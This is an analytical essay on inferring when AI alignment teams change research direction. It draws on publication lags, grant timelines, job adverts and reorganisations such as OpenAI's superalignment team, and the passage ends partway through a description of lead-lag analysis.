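None of these results shows how many months to subtract from an alignment paper's publication date to estimate when the decision was made. The retraction study dates events by year and can detect a researcher's move only once they publish. Pivot size, which is based on the journals a paper cites, is also too coarse to detect many changes within alignment. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of the working paper, questioned the use of journals rather than fields to measure pivots. Hill and colleagues also found the penalty when they used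 fields, but a team that switches from sparse autoencoders to another interpretability method may keep citing work from the same conferences and preprint servers, so its pivot size could be close to zero even if it had dropped its entire research programme.

Some evidence suggests that scientists respond more quickly to outside pressure. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 who had worked only with colleagues in other countries. The first group began to change topics more in 2019, soon after the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative against suspected economic espionage. They were also more likely to change topics before receiving any new grant. These scientists had strong personal reasons to change topics, so their behavior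 is probably a poor guide to how people respond to an ordinary disappointing result.

### Who adapted to deep learning

The direction of machine learning research changed greatly after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet far outperformed earlier methods at recognising images. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026; first posted in 2025) followed 5,359 scientists who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012. The study gave each scientist a yearly "persistence" score, from 0 to 100, for how similar their papers that year were to their earlier work.

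Scientists who had published a lot the year before changed direction less, as did those in long-standing teams. After 2013, a score 10 points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers per year, but also with a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. This gap in citation rank was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew over the following years. Continuing with older methods therefore did little visible harm at first, which may help explain why people did it. The size of the gap is less certain, because when Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of scientists with similar records before 2013, the more persistent ones ranked only about one percentile point lower, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

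Scientists with persistence scores above 75 made up 3.9 percent of the yearly records after 2012 but produced 15.5 percent of the papers. If the same holds for an alignment technique in decline, a count of papers will overstate how many people are still committed to it. Counting distinct authors as well as papers would help.

The study also shows how tracking a fixed group of scientists can mislead. The number of its scientists publishing at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, and had recovered only to 841 by 2022. Bao and colleagues attribute the slow recovery to the effort of adapting. But they had selected people who published between 2003 and 2012, some of them only once, so some decline was inevitable once that period ended. Picking a group because its members recently published on a technique will create the same kind of drop. It is safer to pick them from an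 earlier period and start measuring some time before the suspected decision.

Only 65 of the 5,359 scientists submitted a paper to the first ICLR, the new deep learning conference, in 2013. Many of those who changed did so only partially, and about 60 percent of the later yearly records had scores between 25 and 50. The scores don't show when anyone decided to change, because they come from published papers and give one value per year. The older methods also still worked when deep learning became an attractive new option, so a team whose method has just failed a test may well move sooner.

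### Telling a last paper from a new commitment

A project's start date is the best evidence of whether a late paper belongs to the wind-down. If the project began before the suspected decision, the paper is compatible with that decision, however late it appears. If the project began afterwards, either the decision came later than the observer thought or it left some of the old work in place. The exception is a project that someone had already promised, such as an internship. If a paper relies on a model released after the suspected decision, the team must have run some of the experiments after that decision, though they may only have added them to an older project.

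New authors can be evidence that a team continued with a technique or that it moved on. If someone who joined after the suspected decision is first author of a paper on the old technique, the team probably put new effort into it. But a new name in the middle of the list may belong to a colleague who helped finish the paper while its original author moved to other work. New co-authors on a different subject suggest that the team moved on. Among 951,000 five-author papers from 2020, Hill and colleagues found larger pivots when more of the co-authors were new. Bao and colleagues found that teams adapted to deep learning partly through new collaborators.

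Follow-up work is stronger evidence of commitment, especially a second project that depends on the first. If projects take ten months and authors may wait another five before posting, the lack of a follow-up only starts to be informative after fifteen months.

Statements about future work in a paper's conclusion deserve less trust than they usually get, because authors list such work out of habit, even when they have no intention of doing it. A plain statement that the team has stopped is much more useful. An offer of code "for others to build on" also suggests this, though less strongly. Comparing versions of a paper can help narrow the date of the decision. If authors promise a larger study in the first preprint and drop the promise in a revision four months later, they may have changed their plans in between, although a reviewer could also have asked them to cut it.

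The new hire's May paper looks like part of the wind-down, since she began the project before the March decision. Suppose the team posts another paper on the technique the following January, and that paper builds on a model released in August and was led by someone who joined in July. It couldn't be explained as finishing old work, so an observer who had dated the team's exit to March would have to reconsider.

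## Reading grant records

A team that has given up on a technique may keep publishing on it because it promised a funder results. Grant records help an observer judge how long such promises last, and can show when the funder lost interest. Researchers decide to propose a project, and a funder decides to pay for it, often many months later. The date in a grants database is usually closer to the funder's decision.

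### From a call for proposals to a first paper

The usual order is call, application, decision, start, public listing and first paper, although a slow listing can appear after the paper.

At large public funders, much of the delay comes before the project starts. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. For applications that succeed on the first try, NIAID's *Timelines & Due Dates* gives 8 to 20 months from the application deadline to the award. In an example from NIAID's *Where to Check in an Opportunity for the Earliest Start Date*, a researcher who applies in June 2024 can start in April 2025. The researcher had chosen the topic by June 2024, months before the funder decided to support it.

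An advisory council reviews applications about seven months after the deadline, according to NIAID's *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council*. Final decisions often come in batches, as NIH's *Why Does It Take Time After Advisory Council* (2026) explains, so several awards on one topic in the same week don't necessarily reflect new interest from the funder. Unsuccessful applicants generally learn the outcome about 14 months after the council date, or roughly 21 months after they applied.

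Alignment funders move faster. Staff at the largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), typically investigate a possible grant for one to three months, or four to six if it is complex or runs for several years, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. Senior staff then take a week or two to approve it conditionally, and a partner organisation does legal checks and pays the grant. More than 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have eventually received funding, so the date of conditional approval is the best decision date for these grants. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for individuals and US nonprofits, 50 for US universities and 76 for universities elsewhere. The page is inconsistent about whether the wait is counted from conditional or formal approval, so the wait from conditional approval may be somewhat longer.

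In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research, Open Philanthropy promised to reply to a short expression of interest within two weeks and to decide roughly two months after a full proposal. A hypothetical team at a US university might have gone through the process as follows, if it took the median time to get paid and the listing followed three months later.

| Step | Date | What outsiders could see |
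| --- | --- | --- |
| Expression of interest | 1 March 2025 | Nothing |
| Invitation to apply in full | 15 March 2025 | Nothing |
| Full proposal | 1 April 2025 | Nothing |
| Funding decision | 1 June 2025 | Nothing |
| Payment and start | 21 July 2025 | Perhaps an announcement by the team |
| Database entry | 21 October 2025 | The grant and its amount |
| First preprint | June 2026 | The paper |

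Outsiders learn of the grant nearly five months after the decision, but eight months before the first paper. Open Philanthropy expected single projects under this call to last six months to two years. Coefficient Giving gave the same range in a later call, which took proposals up to February 2026.

A funder's call for proposals is the earliest public sign of what it wants. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, starred its favorites and warned applicants that it would set a high bar for a few others. For work on finding the features inside a model, it wanted to diversify "beyond sparse autoencoders", which it described as the most widely studied approach. Outsiders could read this before Open Philanthropy made any grants under the call. But a call shows a preference without committing money to any one topic. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some projects outside its list and thought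 its priorities would probably change.

### Which date a listing gives

Coefficient Giving prefers grantees not to discuss a grant publicly until it has paid them. It usually lists a grant "a few months" after making it, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. It sometimes waits for a grantee's own announcement, combines similar grants in one entry, or withholds a grant for safety or privacy reasons. In the past, a backlog could also cause delays, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*.

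The old Open Philanthropy database had one date column, with no separate start and end dates. An observer should check that column against the known start dates of a few grants before relying on it. Saving a copy of the database every month also shows when each entry first appeared, which may differ from the entry's listed date.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, has reported much less often. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers sixteen months of grantmaking and lists 327 grants under a single payout date, 1 April 2023. An observer who used that date would place a grant from January 2022 about fifteen months too late and would see a large burst of funding in one month. Another sixteen months of steady grantmaking could then look like a gap followed by a second burst. Some grants never get a public report because 52 grantees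 asked the fund not to include one.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest of funders, noted that the Long-Term Future Fund had not posted a payout report in a long time. A lack of recent entries is therefore very weak evidence of what the fund has been supporting.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, makes its awards in rounds. Its 2026 rounds closed between April and July, and it planned to announce recommendations between September and November. Applicants would wait four or five months if the rounds finished in the order they closed. Monthly counts of its awards mostly reflect this schedule, much as monthly counts of conference papers reflect deadlines. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a similar process, planned to complete its first round in two months and run four a year. Manifund, an online platform where individual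 grantmakers choose projects, can complete a grant in public within days. Its award dates are probably the closest in alignment funding to the dates when decisions were made.

### New awards and active grants

Suppose a funder makes twelve three-year grants every January, six of them for one agenda. It then stops funding that agenda but still makes twelve grants a year.

| Year | New awards to the agenda | Share of new awards | Active grants on the agenda | Share of active grants |
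| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last year before the change | 6 of 12 | 50% | 18 of 36 | 50% |
| First year after | 0 of 12 | 0% | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Second year after | 0 of 12 | 0% | 6 of 36 | 17% |
| Third year after | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0 of 36 | 0% |

The funder stops making new awards for the agenda at once, but its active grants take three years to run out. In the first year after the change, a third of its current grants still support the agenda. Both shares are correct, but only the share of new awards shows when the change happened. If the grants lasted one year, the two shares would fall together.

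New awards are a noisier measure because there are fewer of them. Suppose the funder makes one award a month, and each has a 50% chance of going to the agenda. By chance alone, the agenda will receive no awards in one of every eight three-month periods and one of every 64 six-month periods. An outsider therefore needs about half a year of awards, plus the listing delay, to be fairly confident that the funder's preferences have changed.

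A growing budget can also make steady support look like a withdrawal. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. An agenda that received $40 million in both years would fall from 10 percent of the total to 4 percent. Counting grants instead of dollars can mislead too, because awards under the 2025 call could range from $50,000 to $5 million. A real withdrawal should eventually lower the number of grants, their value and their share of the total, so all three are worth tracking.

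Awards from a large call for proposals will bunch together, so a drop in awards afterwards may only mean that the call has ended. Open Philanthropy, for example, planned to spend about $40 million over five months on its 2025 call.

Some new awards mark the end of support. Open Philanthropy's old database listed a $55,000 "Exit Grant" to Animal Nepal, an animal welfare group. Funders generally make such grants to ease a grantee's loss of support, so counting one as a new commitment would mistake the funder's withdrawal for new support. When a funder declines to renew a grant and offers no exit grant, the decision usually leaves no entry, and an observer can only notice that the old grant has ended and nothing has replaced it.

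### How long papers take to follow

Estimates of the time from grant to paper differ mainly because studies count different papers. Riley, Bibb and colleagues (2020), in *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s*, studied 27,016 NIH grants awarded from 2008 to 2014 and found a mean of 15.2 months from the start of a project to the first paper that credited the grant. Grants for clinical trials took seven or eight months longer than other grants. Outside the behavioral and social sciences, the standard deviation was 13.8 months, about as large as the mean.

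This figure probably understates how long new funding takes to produce a paper. Researchers can credit a grant on any paper, however loosely related, and Riley and colleagues had to remove nearly 16,000 papers that came out before their projects started. A paper published a month after the start would have stayed in the data, although its researchers must have done nearly all the work before then. The first paper is also a poor guide to the rest, because the average grant had 17 papers.

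An earlier study, *Metrics Associated With NIH Funding* (Boyack and Jordan, 2011), found a median lag of three years for new NIH grants. That figure appears to cover all papers that credit a grant, which would explain much of the difference from Riley and colleagues' 15 months.

*Acknowledgement Lag and Impact* (Ihli, 2016) also counted every paper, using awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine. Among 64,178 pairings of an award with a paper that acknowledged it, the most common gap between award and publication was three years. In computer science, the median was four years, with 27 percent of papers appearing within two years of the award and 14 percent taking seven years or more. These lags are probably longer than those in alignment research, because Ihli studied journal articles rather than conference papers or preprints.

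Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, followed NSF and NIH grants for fourteen years from their start in 2011. About half of the NSF grants and a third of the NIH grants produced at least half of their papers within the first two years. Qian and colleagues counted grants and Ihli counted papers, so their result can look much faster than Ihli's without contradicting it. Suppose one grant yields two papers, both early, and another yields eighteen, of which three are early. Half of the grants produced at least half of their papers early, but only a quarter of the papers were early.

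Qian and colleagues also found that about 35 percent of NSF grants produced at least half of their papers within a single year. Much of that early output presumably came from work researchers had begun before the money arrived. Across all grants, output typically peaked two to four years after the start.

An observer can't assume that these lags hold for alignment, because projects under Coefficient Giving's calls typically last between six months and two years, and authors often post preprints long before formal publication. The lag is also hard to measure directly. All of these studies rely on links between papers and grants, mostly from authors' acknowledgements, but Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* says that grantees may leave the funder out. A search for its name in papers will therefore miss some of the work it funded. Matching grantees' names to authors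 would find more, but might include papers that the grant didn't support.

### When the money stops

Spending and staffing can change within weeks of a loss of funding, long before papers do. In *Science, Interrupted*, Tham (2020) studied labs with R01 grants, the standard NIH award for an independent research lab. NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study, but some labs waited more than 30 days after their old funding expired. Tham used university payment records to compare these labs month by month with labs that had no such gap.

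Interrupted labs with only one R01 began to spend less than the others about three months before their grant expired. At the lowest point, they spent 94 percent less, and they caught up about nine months after the expiry date. In the month after expiry, they paid 64 percent fewer people. Labs with several major grants kept their total spending steady, although they paid 19 percent fewer people.

The early fall may partly reflect higher spending in the comparison group, because NIH can let a lab draw on a renewed grant up to 90 days before it officially starts. The payment records also cover only NIH grants, so a lab that paid nobody from its grant may still have been working, with some researchers paid by the university.

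Tham's estimates of the effect on the number of papers were close to zero, but Tham considered them too imprecise to rule out an effect. Labs may have used the gap to write up old results, or the damage may have been spread over several years of publications. An observer who followed only the papers would have missed a near-total collapse in spending.

The gaps also had lasting effects on lab staff. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked staff to US tax and earnings records. In labs with a single R01, an interruption made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40 percent. For graduate students and postdocs, the increase was 6.1 points. The study found no effect on faculty or on staff in labs with several R01s. Gaps of more than 90 days had no larger effect than shorter ones. One lab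 head told the researchers that a technician had taken another job before the money came through.

A small alignment nonprofit with one main funder is probably like a lab with a single R01. Staff who leave after a grant ends may still believe in the research but need a salary. A team inside a large AI company doesn't depend on grants in this way, so departures there would need a different explanation.

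Publication counts will also be slow to show the harm from the US government's 2025 grant terminations. Under the pattern Qian and colleagues found, a grant that began in 2024 would have reached its peak output between 2026 and 2028. Payment records could show the effect much sooner.

### Shifts that grant records hide

A *no-cost extension* gives a grantee more time without more money. Coefficient Giving asks grantees to request one at least a month before the grant ends. Extensions are common enough at NIH that Tham assumed most six-year R01 periods were five-year grants with an extra year. If the invented funder extends its last six grants to the agenda by a year, the agenda accounts for 6 of 42 active grants (14 percent) in the third year after the change, instead of none, even though the funder has made no new commitment.

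Work funded by a grant can continue after the grant's official end date. Coefficient Giving treats money as used if the grantee has formally committed it by that date, for example by signing a contract. Some of its grants have no end date, and grantees can keep using the money for the same project until it runs out.

*Regranting* happens when one funder gives money to another, which then chooses the final recipients. The first funder's records show the date of the transfer but not the later choice of research topics. The *AI safety funder bulletin* warns that its totals may count some regranted money twice, citing Coefficient Giving's donations to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants, and another fund's grants through Manifund. Suppose a funder stops supporting an agenda directly but gives $5 million to a regranter who likes it. The agenda may lose no funding, although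 the funder's list shows a complete exit. Tracing the money to its final recipients avoids both this mistake and double counting.

The payer named in a financial record may also differ from the organization that recommended the grant. Coefficient Giving usually recommends grants that other bodies pay, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Someone who searches financial records only for payments from Coefficient Giving will miss most of its grants.

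Unrestricted grants, which funders often label "general support", let an organisation decide how to use the money. They can show when a funder supported the organisation, but not when the funder became interested in a particular technique. An organisation with such funding can abandon its main research agenda without any change in its grants, much as MIRI changed direction in 2020 while forecasting a similar budget for the next year. Conversely, if a funder ends general support because it doubts the organisation's management, an observer may wrongly conclude that it has lost faith in the research.

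A funder can also add money to an old entry. According to Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*, a copy of an Open Philanthropy listing, Open Philanthropy gave the Oxford research centre more money in August 2019 and raised the amount on the original entry. A count of new entries would miss this addition, and a total of amounts by date would place it too early. The listing included a note about the change, but without one, a reader would need an older copy of the database to detect it.

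Researchers can change topic within a restricted grant, too. Coefficient Giving lets grantees propose significant changes to their activities and only sometimes amends the formal documents, so the public entry may still describe the original plan. Li and Yan (2019), in *Are NIH-funded publications fulfilling the proposed research?*, compared the concepts in NIH grants with those in the resulting papers and found that grant size was one factor related to how well they matched. For a single alignment grant, reading the papers alongside the original description is simpler. If a team won a two-year grant for sparse autoencoders and its second-year papers are all about another method, the team changed course during the grant, even though the funder's records show two years of support for the original topic.

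## Reading job postings and team changes

A team inside a large AI company can change direction without any grant starting or ending, but it often needs different people for the new work. Outsiders can see the job postings, and sometimes learn that a team has a new name or boss. These signs can appear months before the first paper on the new subject, but they are easy to misread because companies advertise jobs and rearrange teams for many reasons unrelated to research.

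### From approved headcount to first paper

If the invented team needs one more researcher for the work it chose in March, the company must first approve the headcount, meaning the permission and money to employ another person.

| Step | Date | What outsiders could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company approves the headcount | 10 April 2026 | Nothing |
| Team lead writes the advert | 24 April | Nothing |
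| Company publishes the advert | 4 May | The advert |
| Company takes the advert down | 11 May | Its absence |
| Candidate accepts the offer | 26 June | Nothing |
| First day at work | 29 July | Perhaps a post by the new hire |
| Staff page changes | 1 September | A new name |
| First preprint | January 2027 | The paper |

The advert appears a month or two after the decision and eight months before the paper.

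*Job Recruitment and Vacancy Durations in Germany* (Davis, Röttger and colleagues, 2014) measures the time from advert to first day for 55,000 hires between 2000 and 2010. For engineers, chemists, physicists and mathematicians, employers took an average of 53 days to choose someone and waited another 33 for the person to start. The averages across all occupations were 49 and 27 days, or 76 in total. Employers had planned for a total of 53, so a start date in an advert is probably optimistic.

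Adverts can disappear long before anyone gets the job. In *Application Flows*, Davis and Samaniego de la Parra (2024) examined 7.5 million adverts posted from 2012 to 2017 on Dice.com, an American job board for technical workers. Adverts stayed up for a median of seven days and a mean of 9.4, while filling a comparable job took more than four times as long. *Looking for a job?*, a UChicago News article on the same research, gives an average of 45 days to fill a post. Dice put the US average for all jobs in 2016 at 28.3 working days, or nearly six weeks, but counted only the time until the candidate accepted the offer.

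These averages describe ordinary employers, and AI laboratories could be faster or slower. A laboratory that wants a well-known researcher might make an offer within days, while a doctoral student who accepts an offer in the autumn might not start until the following summer. A new hire's first paper can also be a poor guide to when work began at the laboratory, since it may describe work from a previous job.

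### What adverts hide

Some employers keep an advert for a "research scientist" up all year and interview whenever a good candidate applies. These standing adverts are overrepresented in any single look at a careers page. If a company publishes one advert a week, each for seven days, and keeps five others up permanently, only five of the 57 adverts it shows over the year are permanent, but a visitor on any given day sees six adverts, of which five are permanent. Newly published adverts are therefore more informative than the set open at any one time, as with grants.

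Some employers advertise when they have no job to fill. In *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, Ng (2024) estimated that up to 21 percent of adverts may be such "ghost jobs", and found them more common in specialised industries and larger firms. The big AI companies fit both descriptions. Ng suggests that firms want a supply of candidates in case someone quits, or want to learn what salaries people expect. An extra advert also costs almost nothing. One employer who needed one hire had paid a job site for three listings, so she had no reason to leave the other two empty.

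The 21 percent is a rough figure. Ng used a language model to classify about 269,000 interview reviews on Glassdoor, a site where candidates describe employers, and could not check whether the jobs existed. In one review that Ng treats as a possible sign of a ghost job, the candidate mostly complains about a slow process and interviewers who asked no case or teamwork questions. Ng's definition also includes posts that the employer hopes to fill eventually.

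Job adverts often contain wording from earlier ones. A busy manager may copy last year's text, including a request for experience with a technique the team has since dropped. Other descriptions are so general ("help make advanced AI safe") that they would fit the team before and after almost any change. The company's own careers page is a better source than a job board, because recruitment and staffing firms posted 67 percent of the adverts in the Dice data, and several firms may advertise the same job.

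A team can also change its work without advertising jobs, by moving in colleagues from other teams. This is probably the fastest way to staff a new project, so a lack of job adverts for a new subject is weak evidence that nobody is working on it.

### Edits, new names and missing roles

An observer can learn more from an edit to a standing advert than from the advert itself, because somebody had to decide to make the edit. If the invented team's advert listed experience with the old technique in February and experience in testing model behaviour in May, the team probably changed what it wanted in between. The observer should first check the company's other adverts, because if they all changed in the same week, the personnel department may have introduced a new template. A change to the paragraph about the team's current projects deserves more weight than a change to the list of qualifications,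 which managers often write more loosely.

A new team name usually means that someone senior has agreed to regroup people, though sometimes only the name has changed. To tell which, a reader can check who leads the team, whether its described projects differ from the old ones, and whether the old name still appears in other adverts.

When a job advert disappears, the company may have filled the role, cancelled it or stopped taking applications while it interviews. If the German averages held, a new scientist would start about 12 weeks after the search began. A new name on the staff page in the following months suggests that the company filled the role. If nobody appears and the advert never returns, cancellation becomes more likely, though large laboratories often have no public staff page. One cancelled role could reflect a budget cut. If the company removed every role on one technique while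 still hiring for neighbouring teams, that would be much better evidence of a change in research.

### Dating an advert from archived copies

Few companies publish the history of their careers pages, but the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many. The dates of the first and last copies that contain an advert are its "first seen" and "last seen" dates. The company posted the advert at some point between the previous copy and the "first seen" date, and removed it between the "last seen" date and the next copy.

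| Date of copy | Is the advert there? |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March | No |
| 20 April | Yes |
| 15 June | Yes |
| 1 September | No |

The company published this advert between 1 March and 20 April and removed it between 15 June and 1 September, so it was up for between 56 and 184 days. 20 April could be as much as 50 days after the actual publication date. The midpoint of the publication interval, 26 March, is off by at most 25 days, but it is still a guess, so it is safer to report the full interval.

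Other pages can narrow the interval. If the advert had its own web address and the archive holds a copy of that page from 2 April, the company must have published the advert by then, and the interval shrinks from 50 days to 32.

The archive often misses adverts that are posted only briefly. If it saves a copy every 30 days, an advert that is up for seven days has only a 23 percent chance of being captured. *Looking for the Best and Brightest*, a study of US job adverts, describes collecting every advert on a large job board every two weeks, which reduces this problem and dates each removal to within about 14 days. Those copies alone would still miss half of the seven-day adverts. Someone who expects a team to change course should start saving its careers page every few days.

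An advert missing from one archived copy may also reappear in a later one. Davis and Samaniego de la Parra found that employers often took adverts offline for hours or days, for instance to edit them. Many careers pages also load their listings from a separate service, so an archived copy can look empty when jobs were listed. A single blank copy between two full ones shouldn't count as a removal.

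These checks are needed even when an advert carries a date. The job-search company Seeker (2026) compared employers' dates with the dates when it first saw each advert. For 71 percent of adverts from the hiring software Greenhouse, the employer's date was later, so the date in the feed must have changed after publication. An observer who trusted that date could mistake an old advert for a new one.

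### Whether the work or the chart moves first

A manager can move someone to another project in one conversation, but changing who that person reports to may require approval from several executives and an announcement to staff. The official chart therefore often changes later than the work. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Demis Hassabis would give up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quoted an engineer who said the company had already been moving reporting lines away from him "for a while". Google disputed the broader claim that power was shifting from London to California.

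A reorganisation can also come before the change in work it is meant to bring about. The same engineer said that when something at Google is badly underperforming, the company usually responds with a large reorganisation and reallocates computing power and priorities.

Author lists can help tell the two cases apart. If members of two teams published together before the teams merged, the merger probably recognised work they already shared. If joint papers appear only six months or more after the merger, the merger may have led to them. Neither pattern is conclusive, since colleagues also collaborate across teams without any plan to merge.

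### OpenAI's superalignment team

OpenAI created its superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and the team lasted just over ten months.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the team |
| November 2023 | The board fires chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returns |
| 14 December 2023 | The team launches a $10 million grants programme |
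| 18 February 2024 | Grant applications close |
| 17 March 2024 | Last day for the promised replies to applicants |
| 14 May 2024 | Both team leaders resign |
| 17 May 2024 | The team's end becomes public |

The Center for AI Safety gave the July date in its newsletter. When OpenAI announced the team, it promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over four years. It named its cofounder Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, as the team's leaders, and invited applications for research engineers, scientists and managers. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined, so an observer who counted every member as an addition would have overstated the increase in effort.

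The grants programme was misleading in a different way. It was a real commitment to outside researchers, but a poor guide to the team's own prospects. Leopold Aschenbrenner's launch post on For Our Posterity, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, invited applications by 18 February, and OpenAI's own *Superalignment Fast Grants* promised answers within four weeks of closing. The team seemed to outsiders to be expanding that winter, but it was struggling to get computing power. Five people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that the problem got worse after the November crisis, in which Sutskever had voted to fire Altman. In an article on Leike's resignation, Fortune (2024) wrote that Sutskever "seemed to disappear" after Altman's return.

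Even the order of events in May is uncertain. Quartz reported that Sutskever and Leike both resigned on 14 May. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reproduces Leike's post of 17 May, in which he gave the previous day as his last. These dates alone suggest that the team was dissolved because its leaders left. But Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports OpenAI as saying that it had begun to integrate the team's work into other research groups "weeks ago". If so, the reorganisation began in April or early May, before the resignations. OpenAI had an obvious reason to present the change as planned, so evidence of when particular people moved would strengthen its claim.

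The remaining members reportedly joined other research groups at OpenAI. Leike moved to Anthropic later in May, and Sutskever cofounded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, in June. On 28 May, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose first task was to review the company's processes and safeguards over 90 days. That task did not include alignment research, so the committee did not replace the team, though an observer could mistake it for a replacement.

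Papers kept appearing after the team was dissolved. On 6 June, twenty days after the news, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, including Sutskever and Leike, posted *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. In late June, McAleese and colleagues, again including Leike, posted *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, about training a model to find errors in code written by another model. The first paper is on interpretability and the second on scalable oversight, and the team's original plan included both. Research of this size takes longer than a few weeks, so most of the work must have been done before the dissolution. As with OpenAI's robotics team, you could not have detected the team's end from a monthly count of papers.

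The grants could produce papers long after the team ended. UTS, an Australian university, told its researchers that projects would last one to two years. Funding for a two-year project starting in April 2024 would end in April 2026, almost two years after the team did, and the last papers could come later.

### A disputed change in 2026

It can be hard to establish whether a team has ended, as with OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that the company's safety teams would report to a vice-president for both research and safety, and that the head of safety systems, whose work had included the preparedness evaluations, was leaving. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July.

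OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the company had "not disbanded" the team and that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, but disagreed about whether that still amounted to a Preparedness team. An observer can record that responsibilities had changed by August 2026, but not that OpenAI had reduced its work on catastrophic risk by then, because people may have continued the same evaluations under different managers.

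## Choosing signals that move early

The invented team chose its new work in March 2026, but its first preprint on the subject won't appear until January 2027. Anyone who wants to know sooner has to use other signals, which usually take less effort and commitment to produce. The table ranks nine signals from early to late. Each delay is the time between the decision and the date when outsiders can see a trace of it. M marks entries based on measurement, R those based on reasoning, and M+R those based on both.

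| Signal | Act it records | Typical delay | False alarms | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forum posts and progress updates | Researchers describe their work or plans | Days to nine months (R) | Common, because people drop ideas they have posted (R) | Teams that rarely post |
| Fellowship project lists | A mentor offers newcomers a project | One to four months (R) | Fairly common, because some are side projects (R) | Teams without fellows |
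| Calls for proposals | A funder invites work on a topic | One to three months (R) | Fairly common, because no money has moved (R) | Work that needs no grant |
| Job postings | A manager seeks new staff | One to two months (R) | Up to about one in five (M) | Transfers within a company |
| New awards | A funder commits money | Three to six months (M+R) | Rare as a sign of the funder's choice (R), but 65–79% as a forecast of fast growth (M) | Company teams, regrants |
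| Preprints | A team releases finished work | Project length plus up to five months (M+R) | Common after an exit, because old projects finish (R) | Work kept private |
| Accepted papers | Reviewers approve a paper | Project length plus three to five months (M+R) | 73% for one forecast of fast growth (M) | Rejected papers |
| Active grants | Earlier awards are still running | One to three years for an exit (R) | Common after an exit (R) | The date of the change |
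| Citations | Researchers refer to earlier work | The delay of papers, sometimes plus years (M+R) | Common, because critics also cite a method (R) | Work nobody has cited yet |

Most of the measurements come from outside alignment, and the ranking is a judgement about a typical project. The nine-month limit for posts and updates is based on OpenAI's robotics team, whose closure took that long to become public. Fellowships pair newcomers with an experienced researcher for a few months, and mentors often describe their projects before the fellows start. But a mentor may use a fellowship to try an idea they wouldn't spend their own time on.

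The figure for job postings is the rough estimate of "ghost jobs" from Ng. Ng also cites a survey of 1,045 hiring managers, which found that employers planned to fill only 16 percent of advertised jobs within a month. This is weaker evidence of ghost jobs than it sounds, because choosing a scientist often takes longer than a month.

An award is good evidence of what the funder wants, but a poor forecast of whether the wider field will follow. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, compared the grants of eight funders with the later growth of biomedical topics. A topic counted as fast-growing if the number of papers on it per year at least tripled, to 100 or more, within three years of the forecast. About 20 percent of all candidate topics did so. Among candidates that a funder had already named in a grant, the share ranged from 21 percent for NIH to 35 percent for the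 Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which had a small sample. Gracia matched topics by exact name, so grants that described a topic in other words didn't count. Gracia has a financial interest in a company that sells its own lists of emerging topics.

The delay between papers and citations varies by topic. *A Statistical Framework for Detecting Emergent Narratives in Longitudinal Text Corpora* (2026) compared citations between 1970 and 2018 with attention to economics topics associated with Nobel prizes. In one finance topic and one macroeconomics topic, attention and citations rose and fell almost together. In a topic on economic growth, citations matched earlier attention much better than attention at the same time.

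### Whether grants come before papers

*Lead-lag analysis* estimates how far one series runs ahead of another by sliding them past each other until their rises and falls line up. Shi, Nallapati and colleagues (2010), in *Who Leads Whom*, used it to compare about 471,000 computer science papers, mostly from journals, with about 17,000 NSF awards. They worked from the abstracts, for the years 1991 to 2008, in four steps:

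1. A statistical model sorted the vocabulary of all the abstracts into 150 topics and estimated each abstract's mix. One abstract might be 60 percent security and 40 percent networks.
2. For each topic and year, they averaged these percentages over the papers and, separately, over the awards. This gave the topic's share of each.
3. They standardised each series by subtracting its mean over all years and dividing by its standard deviation. A topic with a small share of papers and a large share of awards could then be compared by the shape of its curve.
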